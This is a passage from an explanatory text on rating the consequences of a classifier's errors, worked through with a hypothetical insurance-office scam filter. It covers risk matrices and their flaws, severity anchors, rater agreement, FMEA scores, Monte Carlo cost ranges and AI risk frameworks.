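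The matrix also leaves out the cost of making customers wait, because the €10 covers only the colleague's time. When the office refers all 74 of the wide filter's flags, the emails wait 74 minutes on average. If each hour a legitimate email waited cost the company €5 in goodwill, the 20 legitimate ones would add about €120 a day. For a hospital that sends urgent scans to a second reader, the wait could matter more than the reader's fee.

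Rare, extreme losses are also hard to see in an average. If one answered scam in 1,000 costs €1 million and the others cost €1,000 each, the average is still about €2,000. An office that answers 6 scams a day should expect a million-euro loss about once every 167 working days, and a small company might not survive it. Cui and colleagues criticise expected values for giving no extra weight to rare catastrophes. Even after 300 answered scams without a huge loss, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Lonkar likewise stresses that observing no errors doesn't prove that the risk is zero.

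Some of the harm falls on people outside the organisation. A scammer who gets into the insurer's files may rob its customers, and the €2,000 figure includes their losses only if the insurer has to compensate them. At Kenwood High School, the students whom police held at gunpoint bore most of the harm from the false alarm. Before the lawsuit, a school district that counted only its own expenses would have put the cost of that alarm at a few minutes of staff time.

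Finally, the matrix treats each email separately, but one error can change how a clerk responds to the next hundred. Suppose the filter wrongly flags a message from an important client, and the clerk deletes it and decides never to trust a flag again. If she handles 1% of the office's mail and cannot spot scams herself, the expected cost rises by 1% of the difference between €120,000 and €13,000, or €1,070 a day. A false alarm that costs €50 in the matrix would then cost more than €5,000 in a working week.

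## Rating consequences when costs cannot be priced

An expected-cost calculation needs a price for every outcome, and some outcomes have no credible price. Baltimore County's school district could have calculated the staff time its false gun alarm took up, but any figure for a 16-year-old facing armed police would have been a guess. The district could still have judged this far worse than a wasted phone call. Organisations usually record such judgements on an ordered scale of severity, and many combine severity with likelihood in a grid called a risk matrix.

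### The risk matrix and its labels

Saberi cites Garvey and Lansdowne's *Risk Matrix* (1998) as the source of the severity ratings for the scam filter. It describes a method that US Air Force teams devised in 1995 to decide which problems most threatened a project, such as a new aircraft radio. A team lists the problems, rates the impact and probability of each, and looks up its priority in a grid. The table shows how probable a problem has to be, at each level of impact, to get each priority:

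| Impact | Low priority | Medium priority | High priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Up to 60% | Above 60% | Never |
| Minor | Up to 40% | 41% to 90% | Above 90% |
| Moderate | Up to 10% | 11% to 90% | Above 90% |
| Serious | Never | Up to 90% | Above 90% |
| Critical | Never | Up to 10% | Above 10% |

A problem's impact is rated negligible if the problem has no effect on the project, serious if it causes major cost increases or delays, and critical if it makes the project fail.

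With only three priorities, many problems tie. One team that used the grid got 7 high, 32 medium and 19 low risks, which gave it little idea where to start. Garvey and Lansdowne therefore added a Borda count, a technique from voting theory. It ranks the problems by impact and again by probability, gives each problem points for its position in each ranking, and adds the points. In their radio example, the grid gave high priority to a minor problem that was almost certain (getting pilots to agree on a control panel) and only medium priority to a serious antenna problem with a probability of 61–90%. The Borda count put the antenna problem first. However, adding a third problem to the list can reverse the order of the other two.

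Saberi's scale runs from insignificant to catastrophic instead of negligible to critical, and has no likelihood axis. Many organisations use the same five labels but define them differently. An injury that needs first aid is minor in *Appendix 1* (2017) from Royal Life Saving, an Australian water-safety charity, but insignificant in a template from VMIA, which insures public bodies in the Australian state of Victoria. VMIA's template also treats any loss below $10,000 as insignificant, while the Ethical Trading Initiative's *Impact Table* treats a loss above $10,000 as catastrophic. Both thresholds may suit the organisations that use them, but an outsider can learn very little from a rating of "major".

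### A procedure for rating

The insurance office could rate the consequences of its scam filter in eight steps.

1. Name the event and say what a positive output means. "The filter misses a scam" is too vague, because no harm has happened yet. "A clerk answers a scam that the filter didn't flag" is specific enough to rate. The office should also say whether it is rating one email or a year's worth.
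2. List the four outcomes (true and false positives and negatives) under each of the four responses (accept, ignore, override and refer). This gives 16 cells.
3. Trace what happens next in each cell, including who might still notice the error and whether they could stop the harm.
4. Rate money, injury, legal exposure, service and reputation separately. An average would let four low ratings hide a death.
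5. Anchor each level with a concrete threshold.
6. Calculate likelihood from the number of cases, the classifier's error rate and how often staff respond in that way.
7. Have two people rate every cell independently before they discuss it.
8. Record their disagreements and reasons, and review the ratings after any incident or change to the filter.

Good anchors describe something a rater can check. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) uses criteria adapted from Britain's National Health Service. Under these criteria, an error that keeps a patient in hospital for 1 to 3 extra days has low severity, and one that adds 4 to 15 days has medium severity. Two nurses could disagree about what "moderate harm" means but would probably count the same number of days. VMIA's *Risk criteria examples* (2026) advises organisations to write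 their own descriptions instead of copying its samples.

The insurance office might use these invented anchors:

| | Money | Injury | Legal exposure | Service | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Under €500 | None | None | Delay of a few hours | Nobody outside notices |
| Minor | €500 to €5,000 | First aid | Breach it need not report | One customer waits for days | A customer complains |
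| Moderate | €5,000 to €50,000 | Medical treatment | Breach it must report | A service stops for a day | Local press coverage |
| Major | €50,000 to €500,000 | Permanent disability | Large fine or lawsuit | A service stops for a week | Many customers leave |
| Catastrophic | Over €500,000 | Death | Loss of its licence | The company cannot operate | Customers leave for good |

### Four cells of the scam filter

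Suppose again that 70% of emails go to clerks who accept the wide filter's outputs, 10% to clerks who ignore it and treat every email as genuine, and 20% to clerks who refer every flag. The office is open 250 days a year. The filter misses 6 scams a day, so clerks who accept its outputs answer 6 × 0.7 × 250 = 1,050 scams a year. The other counts below are calculated the same way, and the ratings are for a single email. An email in any of the four cells is unlikely to injure anyone, so the table leaves injury out.

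| | Events a year | Money | Legal exposure | Service | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative, accepted: clerk answers the scam | 1,050 | Minor to catastrophic | Insignificant to moderate | Insignificant to major | Insignificant to major |
| True positive, ignored: clerk answers the scam | 1,350 | Minor to catastrophic | Insignificant to major | Insignificant to major | Insignificant to major |
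| False positive, accepted: clerk deletes a legitimate email | 3,500 | Insignificant to minor | Insignificant to moderate | Insignificant to moderate | Insignificant to minor |
| False positive, referred: colleague releases the email | 900 | Insignificant | Insignificant | Insignificant | Insignificant |

A scam costs the same money whether the filter missed it or a clerk ignored the flag. The legal rating is higher in the second case, because the company's records show that it had a warning. In the brain-bleed experiment, far more mock jurors sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the bleed than when it had missed it. A single rating for "clerk answers a scam" would hide this difference.

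The colleague also wrongly deletes about 100 of the 1,000 legitimate emails that clerks refer to her each year. These belong with the other deleted emails, because the harm is the same whoever deletes them.

Deleted emails need a range of ratings because their contents vary. If the email is a newsletter, every rating is insignificant. If it is a payment demand from the firm that hosts the claims system, the late fee is still insignificant, but the firm may suspend the account and stop the service for a day, which is moderate. A single rating of "insignificant" would leave out the payment demand, while "moderate" would make it look as if the office had 3,500 moderate incidents a year.

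The range is more useful if the office also records how often each extreme occurs. If 2% of the deleted emails are payment demands, there are 70 a year, and the office can give them their own row. It might then exempt known suppliers from the filter, a remedy that was not apparent from the single row.

Rating events one at a time can also hide a large total. At €50 each, 3,500 deleted emails cost €175,000 a year, a loss that would be rated major if it happened all at once. Vatanpour and colleagues quote a warning from an international standard on risk assessment that users of a matrix cannot add risks together, so no number of low risks makes a medium one. The office could get around this by rating the yearly total as a separate event.

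Ordinary likelihood scales don't help much with a classifier that handles hundreds of cases a day. Outcomes in all four cells are virtually certain to occur within a year, so they would all go in the highest probability band of the Air Force grid. VMIA's sample scale instead rates likelihood by the strength of an organisation's controls, so an event is "unlikely" if most controls are strong. That might suit a rare event such as a fire, but a manager could easily call a filter with 90% recall a strong control even while clerks answer 1,050 missed scams a year. The office has counts, so it should set frequency bands around them.

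### How far raters agree

Independent ratings are worth the effort because experienced people often disagree. In *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, ten accident investigators at a large European airline rated the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the level of risk for each of 12 events. Their agreement was only low to moderate, even though they were professionals assessing real events.

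Discussion may not bring ratings closer together. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, found that assessors gave "vastly different ratings" to the same hazards in public leisure activities, and that the ratings remained widely scattered after long reflection. They trace the differences to assessors' beliefs and worldviews. If that is right, two managers who disagree about the harm from a leaked customer file may both understand the facts. Averaging their ratings would hide a disagreement that someone senior needs to settle.

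Neither study involved classifier errors. Raters in the insurance office would find it easier to rate money and lost hours, which they can count, than reputation, where the anchors still leave a lot to judgement.

The office also shouldn't rely on the percentage of cells on which its raters agree, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two raters rate 20 cells as either insignificant or minor, and agree on 14, or 70%. If each calls 60% of the cells insignificant, they would agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement, which here gives (70 − 52) ÷ (100 − 52) = 0.38. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, so these raters agree much less than 70% suggests.

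### Cox's objections, with numbers

A risk matrix can mislead even when its raters agree completely. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, makes four objections. Matrices can give the same rating to very different risks, and they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Their categories can't show how best to spend money on reducing risk. Both their inputs and their outputs depend on subjective interpretation.

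To test the second objection, suppose a matrix has one frequency band for 1 to 10 events a year, another for 10 to 100, and a single severity band for losses of €1,000 to €10,000.

| | Events a year | Loss per event | Frequency band | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small scams | 12 | €1,100 | 10 to 100 | €13,200 |
| Large scams | 9 | €9,000 | 1 to 10 | €81,000 |

The matrix ranks the small scams above the large ones, even though the large scams cost six times as much. Both kinds fall in the same severity band, but the small scams fall in the higher frequency band.

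Such reversals can happen because the cells cover overlapping ranges of yearly losses, €1,000 to €100,000 in the lower cell and €10,000 to €1 million in the higher one. Narrower bands would shrink the overlap but not remove it. How often a reversal happens depends on where the risks lie within the cells. If frequency and severity are unrelated and both are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same space, the matrix wrongly orders only 1 in 24 pairs with one risk from each cell, so the example is not typical.

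Published matrices can have the same fault. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both get the highest frequency rating, and the second gets a higher priority because each spill is larger, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week.

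Risk matrices perform worst when severe events are rare and mild ones are common, and Cox calls them "worse than useless" in such cases. Suppose that severity and frequency both run from 0 to 1, the matrix divides each at 0.5, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. An event with severity 0.6 has a frequency of 0.15, so its risk is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. The matrix rates it medium because its severity is high. An event with severity 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35 and a risk of 0.14, but the matrix rates it low. In this example, every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so a manager would do better to choose at random than to follow the ratings.

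An organisation that works hardest to prevent its worst accidents tends to create this pattern. If the insurance office requires a second signature on large payments, for instance, its large losses become rare while small ones remain common.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the objection on real data, using 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were indeed rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. Even so, the matrix put none of the real infections in the wrong order, although the largest risk in its "low" category was about 1,000 times the smallest. The researchers found a reversal only after generating extra cases from a curve they had fitted to the data. The matrix rated two of these cases, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, as medium, but rated a real virus with a risk of 3 as low.

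This modestly supports the view that matrices do better in practice than in theory. The test covered only one field, and none of the real infections rated above medium. The "true" risks also depended on severity values from 10 to 100,000 that the researchers had assigned by judgement, so the matrix wasn't tested against measured harm.

### What defenders of matrices say

Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that organisations shouldn't abandon matrices "wholesale", because filling one in gets staff talking about what could go wrong. They want the result to inform a decision, never replace it. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk-management practitioner, values matrices for keeping a workshop on track and directing attention to the highest priorities. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, matrices show senior managers the main risks without overwhelming them with detail.

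In a reply to Cox, Julian Talbot agrees that people should use matrices with caution, but objects that the paper's only consequence table is a poor example and that the paper has no proper descriptions of likelihood. Better definitions would help raters agree, but they wouldn't prevent a reversal. In the example with two kinds of scam, the bands have exact limits and nobody disputes the figures, yet the order is still wrong.

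The evidence that matrices communicate risks well is mixed. In two online experiments with 2,699 people in total, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues found that a matrix wasn't always better than plain text. When each step on the axes stood for a much larger increase than the last, people understood the matrix better if its labels showed this. The insurance office could print "€5,000 to €50,000" on its matrix instead of "level 3".

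The popularity of risk matrices is weaker evidence in their favour. A review in the Journal of Petroleum Technology found 30 oil industry papers that recommended matrices as best practice and gave an example, but it concluded that the method has several inherent flaws. Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions.

A matrix is therefore reasonable for a first sort. The office can safely treat the released emails as less urgent than the answered scams, because the two differ by several levels of severity. It shouldn't use the matrix to choose between two risks in neighbouring cells, or to set a budget. Reducing a high risk slightly might cost €1 million, while changing one setting might remove a medium risk entirely.

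### Scoring the chance that someone catches the error

Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which adds a third score. They rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection. A detection score of 1 means someone will almost certainly catch the failure in time, and 10 means almost nobody will. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

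The detection score suits classifiers that advise a worker, because the worker may catch the error. Suppose the office gives a missed scam 8 for severity and 6 for occurrence. A clerk who reads unflagged mail carefully and spots half the scams might get a detection score of 5, for a priority number of 8 × 6 × 5 = 240. With the same filter, a clerk who trusts it completely would get 10, which doubles the priority number to 480.

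Krisper correctly objects that detecting a hazard doesn't make it less severe, but detecting a scam before paying does make the loss less likely. The objection is stronger when detection doesn't lead to action. At Kenwood High School, reviewers recognised the false alarm within about two minutes, but the police still came. A detection score should therefore reflect the chance that someone catches the error and can stop its effects.

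The office also has to avoid counting the clerks' ability to catch scams twice. If occurrence covers all 1,500 scams that the filter misses in a year, the detection score can account for the ones that clerks catch. But if occurrence covers only the scams that clerks answer, it already reflects the clerks' failure to catch them.

Multiplying the scores is harder to defend. They are ordinal, so 8 is worse than 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Krisper points out that the severity scale also combines different kinds of harm, from annoyances at the bottom to safety failures at the top. The following example assumes that each extra point triples the harm, the number of failures or the chance of missing a failure, depending on the scale.

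| | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 9 | 3 | 3 | 81 |
| Failure B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 |

A is three times as bad as B, even though B has the higher priority number. A's scores add up to 15 and B's to 14, and each extra point triples the risk. Adding gives the right order here because the scales are logarithmic with equal steps. Krisper rejects both adding and multiplying ordinal scores, which is fair when nobody knows how large the steps are. Since 2019, the joint FMEA handbook of the American and German car industries has replaced the priority number with a table that assigns high, medium or low priority to combinations of scores. This avoids the multiplication but brings back some of the problems of a matrix.

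### Cost ranges and structured expert judgement

An organisation often can't give a single price for an outcome but could give a range. Krisper recommends estimating a plausible range for each factor and running a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws values from those ranges thousands of times. The results form a loss exceedance curve, which shows the probability of losing more than any given amount.

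Managers can work out a simple case without a computer. Suppose again that one answered scam in 1,000 costs €1 million and the rest cost €1,000 each. Clerks who accept the filter's outputs answer 1,050 missed scams a year, which would cost about €1 million even if none were a €1 million scam. There is a 65% chance of at least one €1 million loss, which would bring the total above €2 million, and a 28% chance of at least two, which would bring it above €3 million. These figures are much more informative than a rating of "minor to catastrophic", because managers can compare them with the loss the company could survive.

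A range can also show how little the company knows. If the true rate of huge losses could be anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500, the chance of at least one in a year is between 19% and 88%. With a range this wide, better data on the rare losses would help the office more than further discussion of the ratings.

Structured expert judgement is a way of checking whose ranges deserve trust. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's version, experts give a low, middle and high estimate for each quantity, including some that the organiser already knows. The insurance office could ask how many scams staff reported last March, or what share of stolen money the bank recovered. An expert's other estimates get more weight if her ranges for the known quantities contain the true answers about as often as they should and are narrow enough to be useful.

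Even experienced raters need this check. In the airline study, researchers used software to weight the judgements of 14 experienced pilots, and only 4 of the pilots were reliable enough to use as experts. If the insurance office's two raters came from a similar group, there would be about a 50% chance that neither was reliable. A full exercise for every cell might not be practical, but the office could do one for the few cells rated catastrophic.

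Some consequences still need severity ratings instead of ranges. The office can put bounds on a stolen payment, but a hospital may reasonably refuse to put a price on a missed tumour. The hospital could use ranges for money and delays and ratings for deaths and injuries, as long as it doesn't combine the two into a single score.

### What published frameworks record about the worker

Two general frameworks set out what organisations should document about an AI system's effects. In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Organisations that follow it document how people will use and oversee the system's output, what financial and other losses its errors could cause, and how likely and how large each impact is. The framework doesn't prescribe a severity scale or an acceptable level of risk.

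ISO/IEC 42005:2025, an international standard on assessing the impact of AI systems, also gives guidance rather than requirements. It covers the system's purpose, intended uses and foreseeable misuse, its data and model, the setting where people will use it, and the people it could affect. Organisations then record the likely benefits and harms and what they plan to do about them. A company could include "a clerk ignores a correct flag" as a foreseeable use under either framework, but neither provides a set of ratings for each response.

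Business frameworks tend to rate the decision itself. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, based on interviews with 30 executives at nine companies, sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk and recommends how much of each to automate. A clear-cut decision with costly errors, such as whether an AI agent may upgrade a customer's phone plan, needs fixed limits and people who handle exceptions. The framework helps a company decide where to put a reviewer, but it doesn't distinguish a reviewer who checks each case from one who approves everything.

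Under ISO 26262, a car industry safety standard for vehicle electronics, engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability, which is how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm. According to Krisper's summary, when a hazard could cause the most severe injuries and the situation arises on almost every drive, the required safety level rises from B to D, the strictest, as controllability goes from good to poor. But engineers base the controllability rating on what drivers could be expected to do, so one score has to cover both drivers who watch the road and those who have stopped paying attention.

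Saberi's table for skeptics and delegators seems to be the only published scheme that rates a classifier's outcomes separately for different kinds of response. It has no thresholds or frequencies, and nobody appears to have tested whether two people filling it in would enter the same ratings.
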